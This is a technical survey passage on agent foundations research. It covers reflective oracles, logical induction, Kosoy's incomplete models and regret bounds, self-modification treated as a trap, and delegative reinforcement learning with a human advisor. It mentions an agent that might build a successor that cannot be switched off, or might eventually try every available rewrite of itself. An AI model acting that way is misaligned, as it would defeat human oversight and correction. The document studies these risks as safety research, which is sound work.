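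If P(G) differs from 0.3 by a nonzero amount smaller than every fraction 1/n, then some number must be larger than every ordinary whole number. *Reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic* proves that every coherent P obeying the principle assigns probability 1 to non-standard models, which contain such numbers. In these models, "someone eventually presses the button" can be true because the press happens at a step whose number is larger than every ordinary whole number. An agent with these beliefs is poorly protected against endless delay, and Fallenstein and Soares found the procrastination paradox again in this system.

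A commenter on Yudkowsky's post showed that the principle is also too weak to guide the choice of actions. Let G be the sentence "P(G) is less than 0.1", so that P(G) = 0.1. Action A yields 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while action B always yields 5. The agent should take A, which is worth 9 on average. But there seems to be a P that meets every requirement, assigns probability 1 to the agent taking B, and gives G a probability above one half conditional on A. Under this P, the agent expects less than 5 from A, so it takes B and never finds out that it was wrong. Another commenter, who had seen similar cases, explained that the principle need not hold conditional on an action that the agent is certain not to take.

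### Agents that predict each other

Fixed points also let programs predict one another. If program A simulates B while B simulates A, neither finishes. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, gave such programs a common oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions no program could answer unaided. A program can ask the oracle whether a given randomized program, which may itself consult the oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than p. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, it may answer at random.

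The liar's program queries the oracle on whether the program outputs 1 with a probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. The oracle has to return yes half the time, which makes the probability exactly 1/2, where either answer is allowed. As with the 30% sentence, the paradox disappears because no definite answer is available at the exact threshold.

In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein applied these oracles to an old question in game theory. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had shown in 1993 that play in an infinitely repeated game approaches a Nash equilibrium if players act optimally on their beliefs and those beliefs give positive probability to the policies the others actually follow (the "grain of truth"). In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing only their own policy, and in an ε-Nash equilibrium,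 no player can gain more than ε by doing so. The difficulty is finding a large class of policies that also contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

Small classes can have this property. One example, from the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, contains the policy "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then always defect" for every t, and the policy that never defects first. An agent's best response to any belief over these policies is also in the class. Adding tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, puts some best responses outside the class. A Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than anything in its environment, and two agents cannot each be more powerful than the other.

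Leike and colleagues take the class of all environments that a randomized program can generate with the help of one reflective oracle. The average of these environments, weighted by the agent's prior, belongs to the class as well. So does the optimal policy, which chooses between actions α and β like this:

1. With the oracle's help, a program estimates V(α) and V(β), the value of taking each action and behaving optimally afterwards. Both lie between 0 and 1.
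2. It constructs a second program that outputs 1 with probability (V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2.
3. It asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2, and takes α if the answer is yes and β if it is no.

The answer is yes if α is better and no if β is better. If they are equally good, the answer may be random, but then the choice does not matter. Such an agent can therefore include among its hypotheses a world that contains other agents exactly as capable as itself. In learning theory terms, the problem is realizable even though the environment reasons about the agent.

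Realizability did not guarantee learning, however. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails for ever and the second always plays heads, so that they win 2/3 and 1/3 of the rounds. Either could win every round by adapting to the other. But if each player's prior makes it nearly certain that any deviation leads to zero reward for ever, both are acting optimally on their beliefs, so neither deviates or learns that the penalty does not exist.

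The remedy is Thompson sampling, in which the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for it over a long stretch, then draws again. Agents that do this explore enough that each one's probability of playing within ε of a best response approaches 1. This guarantee is weaker than vanishing regret, because it compares the agent only with the best it could still do from its present position. In the two-button example, an agent that has pressed the wrong button cannot improve its reward, so its policy counts as optimal from the next step on, even though its regret measured from the start is 1.

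Leike and colleagues also showed that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, which means a program can produce a sequence of guesses that converges to the oracle's answers, though nobody can tell when a guess has become accurate. At stage k, the program looks for answers to the first k questions, to a precision of 2⁻ᵏ, that agree with what the queried programs do in their first k steps. If it cannot extend an earlier set of answers, it goes back and tries another. Each stage has only finitely many candidates, so the program eventually stops revising its answers for that stage.

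Nine years later, *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues including Leike and Taylor, completed and corrected this work. It stated that the 2016 paper had not fully formulated or proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, in which the players know the game and act as ordinary Bayesians, and it supplied one, again with limit-computable policies. It also constructed an agent that is uncertain about its own future behaviour. The agent learns to predict what it will do later and picks the next action that looks best given that prediction, rather than planning ahead. This requires its actual policy to be one of those it considers possible, which the reflective oracle ensures.

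Kosoy objects that all the agents must share one oracle. Many reflective oracles exist because the definition lets an oracle treat a program that never halts as if it had almost any output. If two agents consulted different oracles, neither could be sure that its class contained the other's policy. Wyeth and colleagues concede that the assumption is critical and hard to justify for separate players, though they consider it sensible for an agent predicting itself. An agent and its successor fall in between, since the agent could pass on its oracle, but only to a successor that uses it.

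### The logical induction criterion

Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematical facts. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, this follows logically from any true statement, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. An agent predicting what its successor's program will output has this kind of uncertainty, because it may have the whole program but not the time to run it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gave a computable method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, including statements about what a program will output.

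"Logical Induction" treats probabilities as prices in a market. On day n the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence φ, and a share in φ is worth \$1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved sentences over time. A trader is a program that decides each day what to buy and sell at the current prices, and it is efficiently computable if its running time on day n grows no faster than some power of n.

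To value a trader's holdings on day n, one considers every assignment of true and false to sentences that does not yet conflict with the published theorems. The trader exploits the market if its net worth, over all days and all such assignments, has a lower limit but no upper limit. The logical induction criterion is then:

> No efficiently computable trader exploits the market.

In a market that meets the criterion, a trader that risks only a bounded sum can make only a bounded profit. This constrains the beliefs that the prices express. Suppose, for example, that the theory neither proves nor refutes φ, but the price of φ sinks towards zero. A trader with \$1 can spend 50 cents when the price falls below 1/2, another 25 cents when it falls below 1/4, and so on, buying at least one share each time. It never risks more than its dollar, but the number of shares it holds grows without limit,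 and each might be worth \$1. The price of φ therefore cannot go to zero if the market meets the criterion.

Sentences about the market itself could cause problems. Let χ be the sentence "the price of χ is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy χ at any price below 50 cents and sell it at any price of 50 cents or more, no price would balance the market. Garrabrant and colleagues require a trader's orders to vary continuously with prices, so there is always a price between its buying and selling prices at which it does neither. Their algorithm combines more and more traders into one "supertrader" and sets each day's prices so that the supertrader has nothing to gain. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account, states the resulting theorem that for any such theorem prover, some computable sequence of beliefs meets the criterion.

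The criterion resembles a regret bound, though the two differ on several points.

| | Vanishing regret | Logical induction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The guarantee holds for | every environment in the hypothesis class | every efficiently computable trader |
| The learner chooses | actions, which may change the environment | prices, which affect only sentences about the prices |
| A loss is | reward missed compared with the best policy | money that a trader wins |
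| Success means | average loss tends to 0 | total loss to each trader stays bounded, if the trader's risk is bounded |
| Speed | sometimes an explicit rate | no useful rate |

In both cases, one learner must do well against all the alternatives without knowing in advance which matters. But a hypothesis in the usual theory describes the whole environment, while a trader can cover just one pattern. If a program only outputs even numbers, a trader can bet on that and ignore the rest of mathematics, and the market must still learn the pattern. Kosoy's incomplete models later allowed hypotheses about environments to be partial in the same way.

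### Trusting one's later beliefs

A reasoner that meets the criterion, called a logical inductor, comes to trust its future beliefs. Let f(n) be a day later than n, which may be as remote as day 2ⁿ. Loosely stated, the self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues is

> Pₙ(φₙ | P_f(n)(φₙ) > p) ≳ p,

where φ₁, φ₂, … is any efficiently computable list of sentences and ≳ allows a shortfall that tends to zero as n grows. Suppose the reasoner now gives a conjecture a 50% chance. If it supposes that its later self will put the chance above 90%, then on that supposition it too puts the chance at about 90% or more. The exact theorem replaces the sharp condition "above p" with one that takes effect gradually just above p, for the same reason that traders must react continuously.

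This trust follows from the criterion, which forbids any trader from making an unlimited profit with a limited stake. If the conditional probability were often clearly too low, a trader could buy φ today, in a bet that is called off unless the later price exceeds p, and then sell φ at that higher price on the later day. Repeating this with a limited stake would earn the trader an unlimited profit.

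This is close to the self-trust that the proof-based agent could not have. The later self has done far more reasoning, and the earlier one trusts its conclusions without knowing what they will be, as the Vingean principle requires. Trust does not run out along a chain of later selves, because they all run the same algorithm and none needs a weaker theory than the one before. As the day n increases, a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic becomes nearly certain that no contradiction has a proof of fewer than f(n) symbols, for any computable function f.

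However, this trust is guaranteed only in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor still meets the criterion if all its prices are set to zero on the 23rd day, or on any finite number of days. The criterion therefore gives an agent no assurance about its beliefs on the particular day it must decide whether to hand over control. A logical inductor becomes reliable through trial and error, by correcting mistakes that traders would exploit. This is harmless when betting on arithmetic but not when building a dangerous successor.

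The theorem is also limited to the same algorithm given more computing time, and does not cover a successor with a different design. It concerns beliefs rather than goals, so a later version could be right about everything and still have different goals.

### From beliefs to decisions

Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm is impractical and makes no decisions, even about which questions to work on. (Kosoy's later metacognitive agents do choose which computations to run.) An agent could use a logical inductor to estimate the expected reward of each action, then take the action with the highest estimate. But the problem from the example with actions A and B would return. If the agent never takes A, every bet on the result of taking A is called off, so traders neither lose money by being wrong about A nor profit by correcting the price.

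*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces an endless series of decisions. For each one, the agent chooses an option and estimates its reward. Each hypothesis is an efficient program that recommends an option and predicts its reward. The agent must meet two conditions. First, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting more reward than the agent expects, the agent must keep testing it, and may keep rejecting it only if the tests show that its predictions are too high.

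Suppose the agent repeatedly chooses between \$5 and \$10, and wrongly believes that taking the \$10 would turn out badly. As long as it takes the \$5, it cannot accurately expect more than \$5. A hypothesis that recommends the other option and promises \$10 outbids that expectation, so the agent has to try the \$10, finds that the promise holds, and cannot settle on \$5. Oesterheld and his co-authors prove that such agents also learn to value a lottery at its average payoff, even when its outcomes come from digits of π that are too hard to compute. Agents that play the Prisoner's Dilemma against one another can settle on mutual cooperation, among other outcomes.

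The agent thus learns about actions as well as sentences, and a hypothesis still need not describe the whole world. But the agent learns by testing hypotheses that promise high rewards, and it may have to do so infinitely often. This works when decisions recur and a bad choice loses only one round's reward. If a hypothesis recommends building a successor that cannot be switched off, the agent may be unable to run any more tests after trying it once.

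## Self-reference restated as non-realizability, 2016–2018

Soon after Leike and colleagues published their work on reflective oracles, Kosoy proposed a different treatment of self-reference that starts from the limits on what an agent can compute.

### An agent too big for its own hypotheses

Suppose an agent weighs a thousand hypotheses, and each needs one second of computing to predict the next observation. To compare them, the agent has to run them all, which takes at least a thousand seconds per step. A hypothesis that described the agent exactly would need at least that long too, far more time than the agent can spend on any one hypothesis. A faster computer does not help, because it speeds up the agent as well as its hypotheses. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) states the general rule that a forecaster always needs more computing time than any hypothesis it uses.

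The world contains the agent, and the agent's actions affect what it later observes. Predicting the world exactly therefore takes at least as much computation as the agent itself performs. So none of the agent's hypotheses can be exactly true, which makes the problem non-realizable.

The same holds if the world contains a successor at least as complex as the agent, or a predictor that can work out what the agent will do. Kosoy told Filan that Newcomb-like problems are for this reason a special case of non-realizability. If an agent could predict its own predictor, it would have a prediction of its own action and could then do the opposite of what was predicted. A self-improving agent likewise has to reason about itself without a perfect model of itself.

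As adamShimi (2021) points out in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped*, the problem can be non-realizable even if the agent knows the true hypothesis, because working out that hypothesis's predictions may be impossible or take far too much computation.

Unlimited computing power does not close the gap either. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, has as its hypotheses all the environments that a program can compute. It gives each program x a weight of 2 to the power of minus its length |x| in bits, so shorter programs count for more, and picks the policy π that maximizes

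> Σₓ 2^(−|x|) · V(π, μₓ),

where μₓ is the environment that x computes. The weights come from Ray Solomonoff's theory of prediction. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls a predictor universal if its forecasts eventually become correct on every computable pattern, and Solomonoff's method achieves this. But no program can compute AIXI's own choices, so if two AIXIs meet, neither has the other among its hypotheses. Kosoy's post *Attacking the grain of truth problem using Bayes-Savage agents* adds that a limit on computing time does not help, since the agent still needs more time than its hypotheses.

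Reflective oracles close the gap, but Kosoy had doubts about them beyond the need for all agents to share one. A shared oracle fixes in advance which Nash equilibrium the agents will play in every possible game, whereas real agents would have to negotiate. It is also unclear what use such an oracle has beyond dealing with other agents that use it. Kosoy expected sensible behaviour towards other agents to follow from a broader ability to cope with environments too complex to model.

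### Hypotheses that leave things out

An agent that cannot simulate an equally powerful agent may still notice some regularity in that agent's behavior. Kosoy therefore allowed hypotheses that constrain the environment without describing it completely. Such an incomplete model is a convex set of probability distributions, so any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in the set.

For a sequence of two bits, the possible distributions over the four outcomes 00, 01, 10 and 11 form a tetrahedron with one outcome at each corner. The rule that the two bits differ allows every distribution on the edge between 01 and 10, and the agent assigns no probabilities to these distributions. This is called Knightian uncertainty. The agent can still assign probabilities to rival rules, as a Bayesian does to rival hypotheses.

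Now suppose the sequence continues forever in pairs, and the second bit of each pair always equals the first. The first bits can be anything, even a sequence that no program can compute, so only the second bit of each pair is predictable. The incomplete model for this rule contains every distribution under which the bits of each pair match with probability 1.

An ordinary hypothesis cannot express only this rule, because it must also assign probabilities to the first bits. Suppose a Bayesian assigns equal prior probability to two hypotheses. Under "copy", the first bit of each pair is a fair coin toss and the second repeats it. Under "mostly ones", every bit is 1 with probability 0.9, independently of the rest. The sequence begins with a hundred 11 pairs. "Copy" gives each of these pairs a probability of 0.5 and "mostly ones" gives it 0.81, so the Bayesian becomes almost certain of "mostly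 ones".

Then the pairs change to 00. In each of the next twelve pairs, after seeing the first 0, the Bayesian assigns a probability below 13% to the 0 that has to follow. It eventually favors "copy" again, but another long run of 11 would reverse that. Whoever chooses the first bits can keep causing these errors forever, even though one of the Bayesian's two hypotheses contains the correct rule. "Copy" loses probability because it predicts the first bits poorly, although the rule places no restriction on them.

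Kosoy's 2017 forecaster avoids this by adapting the market from logical induction. Kosoy calls the traders gamblers, and gives each incomplete model some whose bets are sure to be profitable if the model holds. For the rule about pairs, a gambler can bet that the second bit will match whenever the forecaster gives this a probability clearly below 1, and never bet on the first bits. As in logical induction, no gambler with a limited stake can win an unlimited amount. Kosoy proved that for any countable collection of incomplete models, under mild technical conditions, some forecaster has this property:

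> If the true environment satisfies a model in the collection, the forecasts converge to that model with probability 1.

In the example, the probability the forecaster assigns to a match in the next pair, or in the pair any fixed number of places ahead, tends to 1. This is true even if an adversary chooses the first bits after seeing the forecasts. MIRI's *New paper* (2018) presented the result as a way to make predictions about environments at least as complex as the agent.

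The models can also set bounds on probabilities. If observations take three values, a model may require each value to have a probability of at least 0.1 at every step. Any process seen through a faulty sensor that gives a uniformly random reading 30% of the time meets this requirement.

It is less clear whether an ideal Bayesian needs incomplete models. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane had already tested Solomonoff's predictor on paired bits in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (2011). The raw predictor's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to less than 1 because some programs stop producing output. It can fail to learn the rule linking each pair when the first bit of the pair depends on the predictor's own forecasts. If the two probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1, the predictor learns this rule and every other computable pattern of this kind.

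The rescaled predictor may learn slowly, however. In *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026) proved that the squares of its errors have a finite sum, but their bound on this sum grows exponentially with the length of the program that describes the pattern. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors is unbounded.

Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, obtained a better bound for a version of the predictor that uses a reflective oracle. Her incomplete models specify a lower and an upper bound on the probability that the next bit is 1, and a program computes both bounds from the bits so far. Let dₜ be the distance by which the forecast at step t falls outside these bounds. In any environment that respects the bounds,

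> 2 · E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) · ln 2,

where K is the length of the shortest program for the bounds and C is a constant. If K + C is 100, the forecast falls outside the bounds by more than 0.1 at most about 3,500 times on average.

The proof uses a hybrid hypothesis that keeps the predictor's forecast where the bounds allow it and otherwise moves it to the nearest bound. The Bayesian with two hypotheses lacked such a hybrid, which would have let it combine the best available guess about the first bits with the correct rule for the second. The hybrid has to compute the predictor's forecasts, which the oracle makes possible. Without the oracle, an agent would again need a hypothesis as complex as itself.

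An ideal predictor can learn many partial rules without incomplete models, but an agent with limited computing power cannot rely on this. Kosoy's theorem needs no oracle and applies to a wider range of models, but it proves only that the forecaster exists, without giving a practical way to compute it.

### AIXI's four faults

In 2018 Kosoy set out a research agenda for AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people want. She sought guarantees in the form of regret bounds. If an agent's rewards reflect what people want, a limit on its regret also limits how badly it can serve them. She took AIXI as a model of ideal intelligence and considered four faults that critics had found in it.

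**Traps.** AIXI's hypotheses include both environments of the button example, so the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

**Cartesian duality.** AIXI assumes that the environment can affect it only through its observations, much as Descartes separated the mind from the physical world. Yet someone could break into a robot's computer and change its program. Kosoy proposed treating an event that destroys or rewrites the agent as a move into a state that the environment can never leave, with a reward equal to the expected utility of the universe continuing without the agent. The event is then a possible trap that the agent cannot learn about by experience, because the first occurrence destroys or rewrites the agent.

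**Irreflexivity** is Kosoy's name for the fact that the agent is more complex than any of its hypotheses. She considered it a key obstacle and proposed incomplete models to get around it.

AIXI appears to reason like a causal decision theorist, so it should fail on Newcomb-like problems. Kosoy thought this conclusion was less clear-cut than it seems.

### Learning what one can guarantee

For an agent that acts, an incomplete model Φ is a non-empty convex set of environments. Since the agent has no probabilities for the members of Φ, Kosoy's agenda values a policy by its worst case:

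> V(π, Φ) = min over μ in Φ of V(π, μ).

A collection H of incomplete models is learnable if there is one policy π_γ for each discount factor γ such that, for every Φ in H,

> max over π of V(π, Φ) − V(π_γ, Φ) → 0 as γ → 1.

The first term is the best value an agent could guarantee if it knew Φ, and the second is the value the learner guarantees without knowing Φ. If each Φ contains a single environment, this is the ordinary definition of a learnable class.

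Suppose an agent earns 1 for each bit of the paired sequence that it guesses correctly. It can guarantee an average of 1/2 on the first bits by guessing at random, and 1 on the second bits by copying, so the best average it can guarantee overall approaches 3/4. Now let H contain this model and its opposite, in which the bits of each pair always differ. The agent can guess at random for one pair, see which rule holds and follow it from then on. This lowers its total expected reward by half a unit, so H is learnable.

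If the first bits are all 0, an agent that knew this could earn 1 on every step, but the learnability condition still requires an average of only 3/4. The condition compares the learner with the best guarantee instead of the best policy for the actual environment, so it does not need a true hypothesis. The strength of the guarantee depends on how much the incomplete model leaves unspecified.

A guarantee can also be worthless, for example when one incomplete model covers every way a two-armed bandit might pay out, including never. The worst case is then zero for every policy, so the worst-case rule is indifferent between them, even after one arm has paid out many times. Kosoy had therefore first proposed Leonard Savage's minimax regret rule, which minimizes the largest possible regret. If neither arm ever pays, no policy causes regret, so this rule compares policies by the cases where the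 choice of arm matters. She later used the worst-case value because the mathematics was much simpler.

The worst-case rule can also permit foolish behaviour in situations that the worst case excludes. In an example from *Subagent perfect minimax*, the agent receives \$1 with an unknown probability p, and can then take another \$1 or leave it. In the worst case, p = 0, an agent that always takes the second dollar gets \$1 in total. An agent that takes it only if it did not receive the first also gets \$1, so the rule permits both policies. If p must be at least a small ε > 0, the first policy guarantees an expected \$(1 + ε), and the second, foolish policy still guarantees only \$1. The post concludes that the rule needs a further condition that treats every admissible history as having at least a tiny probability.

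The agenda extends incomplete models to fuzzy ones, in which an environment μ can belong to the model to a degree φ(μ) between 0 and 1. The value of a policy π is then the minimum of V(π, μ) + 1 − φ(μ) over all environments. For an environment of degree 1, this term is just V(π, μ), while an environment of degree 0 cannot affect the minimum because its term is at least 1. For example, one can fix a policy ρ and set φ(μ) = V(ρ, μ). Learning this model amounts to learning to do at least as well as ρ in every environment, which requires no description of the environment.

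None of this explains how the agent should explore. A commenter on another post, *Towards learning incomplete models using inner prediction*, wanted that explained before judging what incomplete models achieve. The commenter also thought that a universal prior over these models would have the same weakness as Solomonoff's prior, namely that some short programs may describe worlds whose inhabitants manipulate the predictions of anyone who uses the prior.

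### Learning to take one box

Kosoy argued that Newcomb's problem changes when the agent has to learn the rules. Suppose AIXI plays the problem repeatedly and sees the contents of box B after each choice. One of its hypotheses is that B is full 99% of the time when AIXI takes only B, and 1% of the time when it takes both boxes. Another is that B is full half the time whatever AIXI does. Each time the predictor is right, the odds in favour of the first hypothesis over the second grow by a factor of 1.98. After ten correct predictions they have grown more than 900-fold, and AIXI takes only B.

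AIXI needs no theory of predictors to take one box. It acts as if that choice put the money there. In Kosoy's view, AIXI may be a causal decision theorist, but the causal relations it learns are not the physical ones.

Kosoy's argument assumes that AIXI tries taking only B at some point. If it always took both boxes, it would nearly always find B empty and might conclude that B is never full. But at Newcomb's stakes, if AIXI otherwise expects B to be empty, a probability of just over 0.1% for the first hypothesis is enough to make taking only B the better choice, even in a single round. Only an unusual prior would keep AIXI from trying it, such as one in which taking only B probably leads to disaster.

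This example led Kosoy to the working hypothesis that learning would mostly solve or dissolve decision theory. She expected to also need a solution to irreflexivity and agents that can modify themselves. She thought that an AI learning human values would learn part of the right decision theory along with them.

The example does not extend to every Newcomb-like problem. AIXI sees what is in box B only after it has chosen, so a hypothesis can treat the contents as a response to the choice. In the transparent version, AIXI sees the contents first, and they depend on what it would do if it saw them. An ordinary environment cannot represent this, because each observation can depend only on past actions and observations. Similarly, in counterfactual mugging, the payment on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. Kosoy thought that irreflexivity had to be solved before such problems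 could be formalized, because the agent cannot simulate the predictor.

Problems that occur only once are harder still for this approach. Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging never recurs, so the agent cannot learn from earlier rounds. A loss confined to a single step also does not affect whether the agent meets the learnability condition. An agent that takes both boxes in its first hundred games and only box B afterwards still meets it. If the single choice affects all later rewards, it may be a trap, and the class may not be learnable. The condition therefore does not determine what the agent should do in the cases philosophers argue about most, unless the agent has already learned what it needs from other experience.

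A commenter on the agenda raised the same difficulty about nuclear war, which people have to avoid by thinking rather than by trying it and learning from the result. Kosoy replied that by "learning" she meant only that the agent does not know the true environment at the start. An agent that already has good evidence against an action need not test it. She hoped to describe the environments in which an agent can always learn enough about a danger before reaching it, but had not yet done so.

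### Trust as a learned regularity

The paired-bits example also applies to the problem of trusting a successor. The first bit of each pair can stand for the successor's answer to a yes-or-no question that is too hard for its builder, and the second for the correct answer, which the builder learns later. The rule that the two bits match then means that the successor's answers are reliable. The builder can learn this rule without being able to predict any of the answers, as the Vingean principle requires, and the successor can be far more intelligent than the builder. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle, because the builder never infers that an answer is true from the fact that the successor has proved it.

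But the builder's trust now rests on a record of past answers. Kosoy's theorem shows that the forecasts converge to the rule if the rule always holds, but the builder can't use it to determine, at any particular time, whether the rule will continue to hold. Even a million correct answers are consistent with a successor that then starts giving false ones. The builder also learns only about answers it can eventually check, and it can collect them only after the successor exists.

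Proof-based agents could at least state the argument that a successor deserves trust because it reasons soundly, even if they could not complete it. An incomplete model can describe a regularity in the successor's answers, but the theory does not explain how the builder could infer from the successor's program that the regularity will last. The agenda keeps the fact that an agent cannot simulate a smarter one but drops the question of why the smarter agent's reasoning deserves trust. It treats the dangers of self-modification as traps.

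## Regret bounds in place of proofs about successors, 2017–2021

A proof-based agent needs a new proof for every successor it considers. In Kosoy's approach, the designer instead proves one theorem about a learning algorithm before it runs, showing that its regret stays below a stated bound in every environment of some class. The theorem covers everything the algorithm does in those environments, including building another agent.

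Suppose that building a certain machine would permanently lower the agent's average reward by 0.3, and that the designer has proved a regret bound of 0.01. Then the agent has at most about a 3% chance of building the machine early on, because a higher chance would by itself break the bound. This follows without anyone examining the machine. Löb's theorem is not an obstacle here, because neither the agent nor the designer has to assert that whatever their own system proves is true. The agent does not act on proofs, and the designer's theorem is ordinary mathematics about a program.

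| | Proof-based agent | Agent with a regret bound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who proves | the agent | the designer |
| When | before each successor or rewrite | once, before the agent runs |
| What | all of this successor's actions are safe | the algorithm loses little in every environment of the class |
| Main assumptions | the axioms are true | the class covers the true environment, the reward reflects what people want, and the algorithm keeps running unchanged |

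### Self-modification as a trap

Regret bounds assume that the agent's algorithm keeps running unchanged, so an agent that rewrites itself violates their assumptions. A regret bound concerns V(π, μ), the value of following the policy π forever. If the agent replaces its program on day 100, a different policy chooses its actions from then on, and the bound no longer applies. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (2025) makes the same point about online learning theory, where regret bounds cover algorithms that adapt to their data but assume that the learning mechanism itself stays fixed.

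Here Kosoy relied on her answer to Cartesian duality, which treats a rewrite of the agent's program as a move into a state the agent can't leave. If the old program could earn 0.8 per step and the new one will earn 0.1, the rewrite is a trap, like the wrong button in the two-button example.

This makes it possible to state the problem in terms of regret, but the usual bounds still do not solve it. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, describes two common ways to obtain a bound. One is to assume that the environment contains no traps, which here means that no harmful rewrite is available. The other is to divide time into episodes and either assume the environment resets after each one or compare the agent in each episode only with the best it could still do, given its earlier actions.

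Like the guarantee for Thompson sampling, that comparison leaves out losses the agent can no longer undo. An agent that installs a harmful program in the first of 1,000 episodes and earns nothing afterwards has an average regret of at most 1/1,000.

Kosoy adds that an algorithm with low regret in this sense across a sufficiently general class of environments keeps exploring, so it eventually enters every trap it encounters. An agent using such an algorithm would eventually try every rewrite available to it.

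### Versions of an agent as players

In the 2018 agenda, Kosoy also proposed treating self-modification as a game whose players are all the possible versions of the agent. The game's state includes the state of the world and which version is in control. Only that version's action affects what happens next, and it can pass control to another version. Game theorists call this a switching-controller stochastic game. A guarantee for learning to play such games would also apply to self-modification.

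Kosoy suggested assuming that the players, which are versions of the agent, all want the same thing, since any rewrite that changes the agent's goal can count as a trap. If they also know the rules, a single planner could work out the best course for all of them, much as in an ordinary decision problem. It is harder to get the versions to coordinate while they are still learning. Suppose the old version earns 0.5 per step, and the new one could earn 1 but would shut itself down if it ever received control. The old version is then right to keep control, and while it does, the new version's plan does not reduce the reward. Neither can gain by changing its policy alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium at half the possible reward.

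The agenda contained no proven theorem about these games, and it gave low priority to recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly makes itself more capable. Kosoy found the idea that this could produce extremely rapid growth intriguing, but thought it had little rigorous support. Even if the idea was sound, she thought it far from clear that the first generally intelligent system would improve itself this way. She still thought recursive self-improvement deserved some attention because it might have implications for AI capabilities and decision theory.

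Kosoy expected the initial algorithm to already run in feasible time and have a near-optimal regret bound. Self-improvement might then consist mainly of fitting the algorithm to its hardware. Each gain would speed up the next, but the best possible implementation would set a limit. She left open whether growth could be exponential for a while before reaching that limit.

These reasons concern how fast an AI might improve. The original problem of trusting a successor arises even if an agent builds only one. To handle that problem, the agenda relied on a method for avoiding traps in general.

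### Delegative Reinforcement Learning

The method lets the agent hand individual decisions to an advisor, such as a human operator. In an earlier version, *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the advisor knew the environment and the reward function, and the agent knew neither. The regret bound required the advisor to be more likely to choose the optimal action than any other action. In *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, Kosoy (2017) weakened this requirement for agents that can observe their own reward.

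The 2019 paper considers environments with finitely many states and actions. The agent sees the current state and knows the reward of every state, but does not know how its actions change the state. For each action a in state s, let

> Q⁰(s, a) = the limit, as γ → 1, of the best value attainable after taking a in s.

An action is safe if no other action in that state has a higher Q⁰. A delay of a few steps is safe, because its cost vanishes in the limit. An action that lowers long-run value is a trap. The advisor is ε-sane if, in every state,

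1. it takes only safe actions, and
2. it has a probability above ε of taking some action that is optimal for all γ sufficiently close to 1.

The agent starts with N hypotheses, each with probability 1/N. Each hypothesis describes how the environment works and how the advisor behaves in every state, and the advisor is ε-sane under all of them. The designer sets an interval length T and a small threshold η for the algorithm.

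1. At the start of an interval of T steps, draw one hypothesis at random according to current beliefs, and adopt the best policy for it.
2. At each step, look up the action this policy recommends. If the advisor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis, take it.
3. Otherwise delegate. The advisor acts, and the agent observes both the action and the new state.
4. Update the probabilities by Bayes' rule, and discard every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below η.
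5. If the hypothesis drawn for this interval is among those discarded, take any action that passes the test in step 2 until the interval ends, and delegate if there is none.

The agent thus checks whether the advisor might take an action, rather than checking directly whether the action is a trap. A sane advisor takes only safe actions, so any action it might take under the true hypothesis is safe.

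Discarding unlikely hypotheses lets the agent take calculated risks, since otherwise one far-fetched hypothesis could make it delegate forever. But the agent may also discard the true hypothesis, with probability at most η(N − 1).

Kosoy proved that for some constant C, the regret averaged over the N hypotheses is at most

> C · [ηN + τ/T + √((1 − γ)T ln N / η) + ((1 − γ)T ln N / η²) · (1/ε + |A|)],

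where |A| is the number of actions and τ measures how much reward a non-fatal mistake can cost. The term ηN covers the risk of discarding the true hypothesis, and τ/T covers the cost of changing plans between intervals. The square root is the cost of following the wrong hypothesis while rewards gradually reveal the right one, and the last term is the cost of delegating.

The last term comes from an argument about information. The agent delegates a recommended action only if two kinds of hypothesis remain: those under which the advisor takes the action with probability above ε, and those under which it never does. Each kind has probability at least η, so the agent gains expected information of at least order ηε by watching the advisor. The agent's initial uncertainty is ln N, so it delegates at most about (ln N)/(ηε) times on average. If no action passes the test after a discard, the advisor's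 choice is informative for a similar reason.

Now let η shrink in proportion to (1 − γ)^(1/4), and let T grow in proportion to (1 − γ)^(−1/4). All four terms then shrink at the same rate, and for γ close enough to 1,

> regret ≤ constant · (1 − γ)^(1/4) under every one of the N hypotheses.

The number of delegations grows roughly as (1 − γ)^(−1/4). If γ rises from 0.9999 to 0.99999999, the agent's horizon of about 1/(1 − γ) steps becomes 10,000 times longer. The bound on regret falls to a tenth and the number of delegations rises about tenfold, so the share of decisions the agent delegates falls to about a thousandth of what it was.

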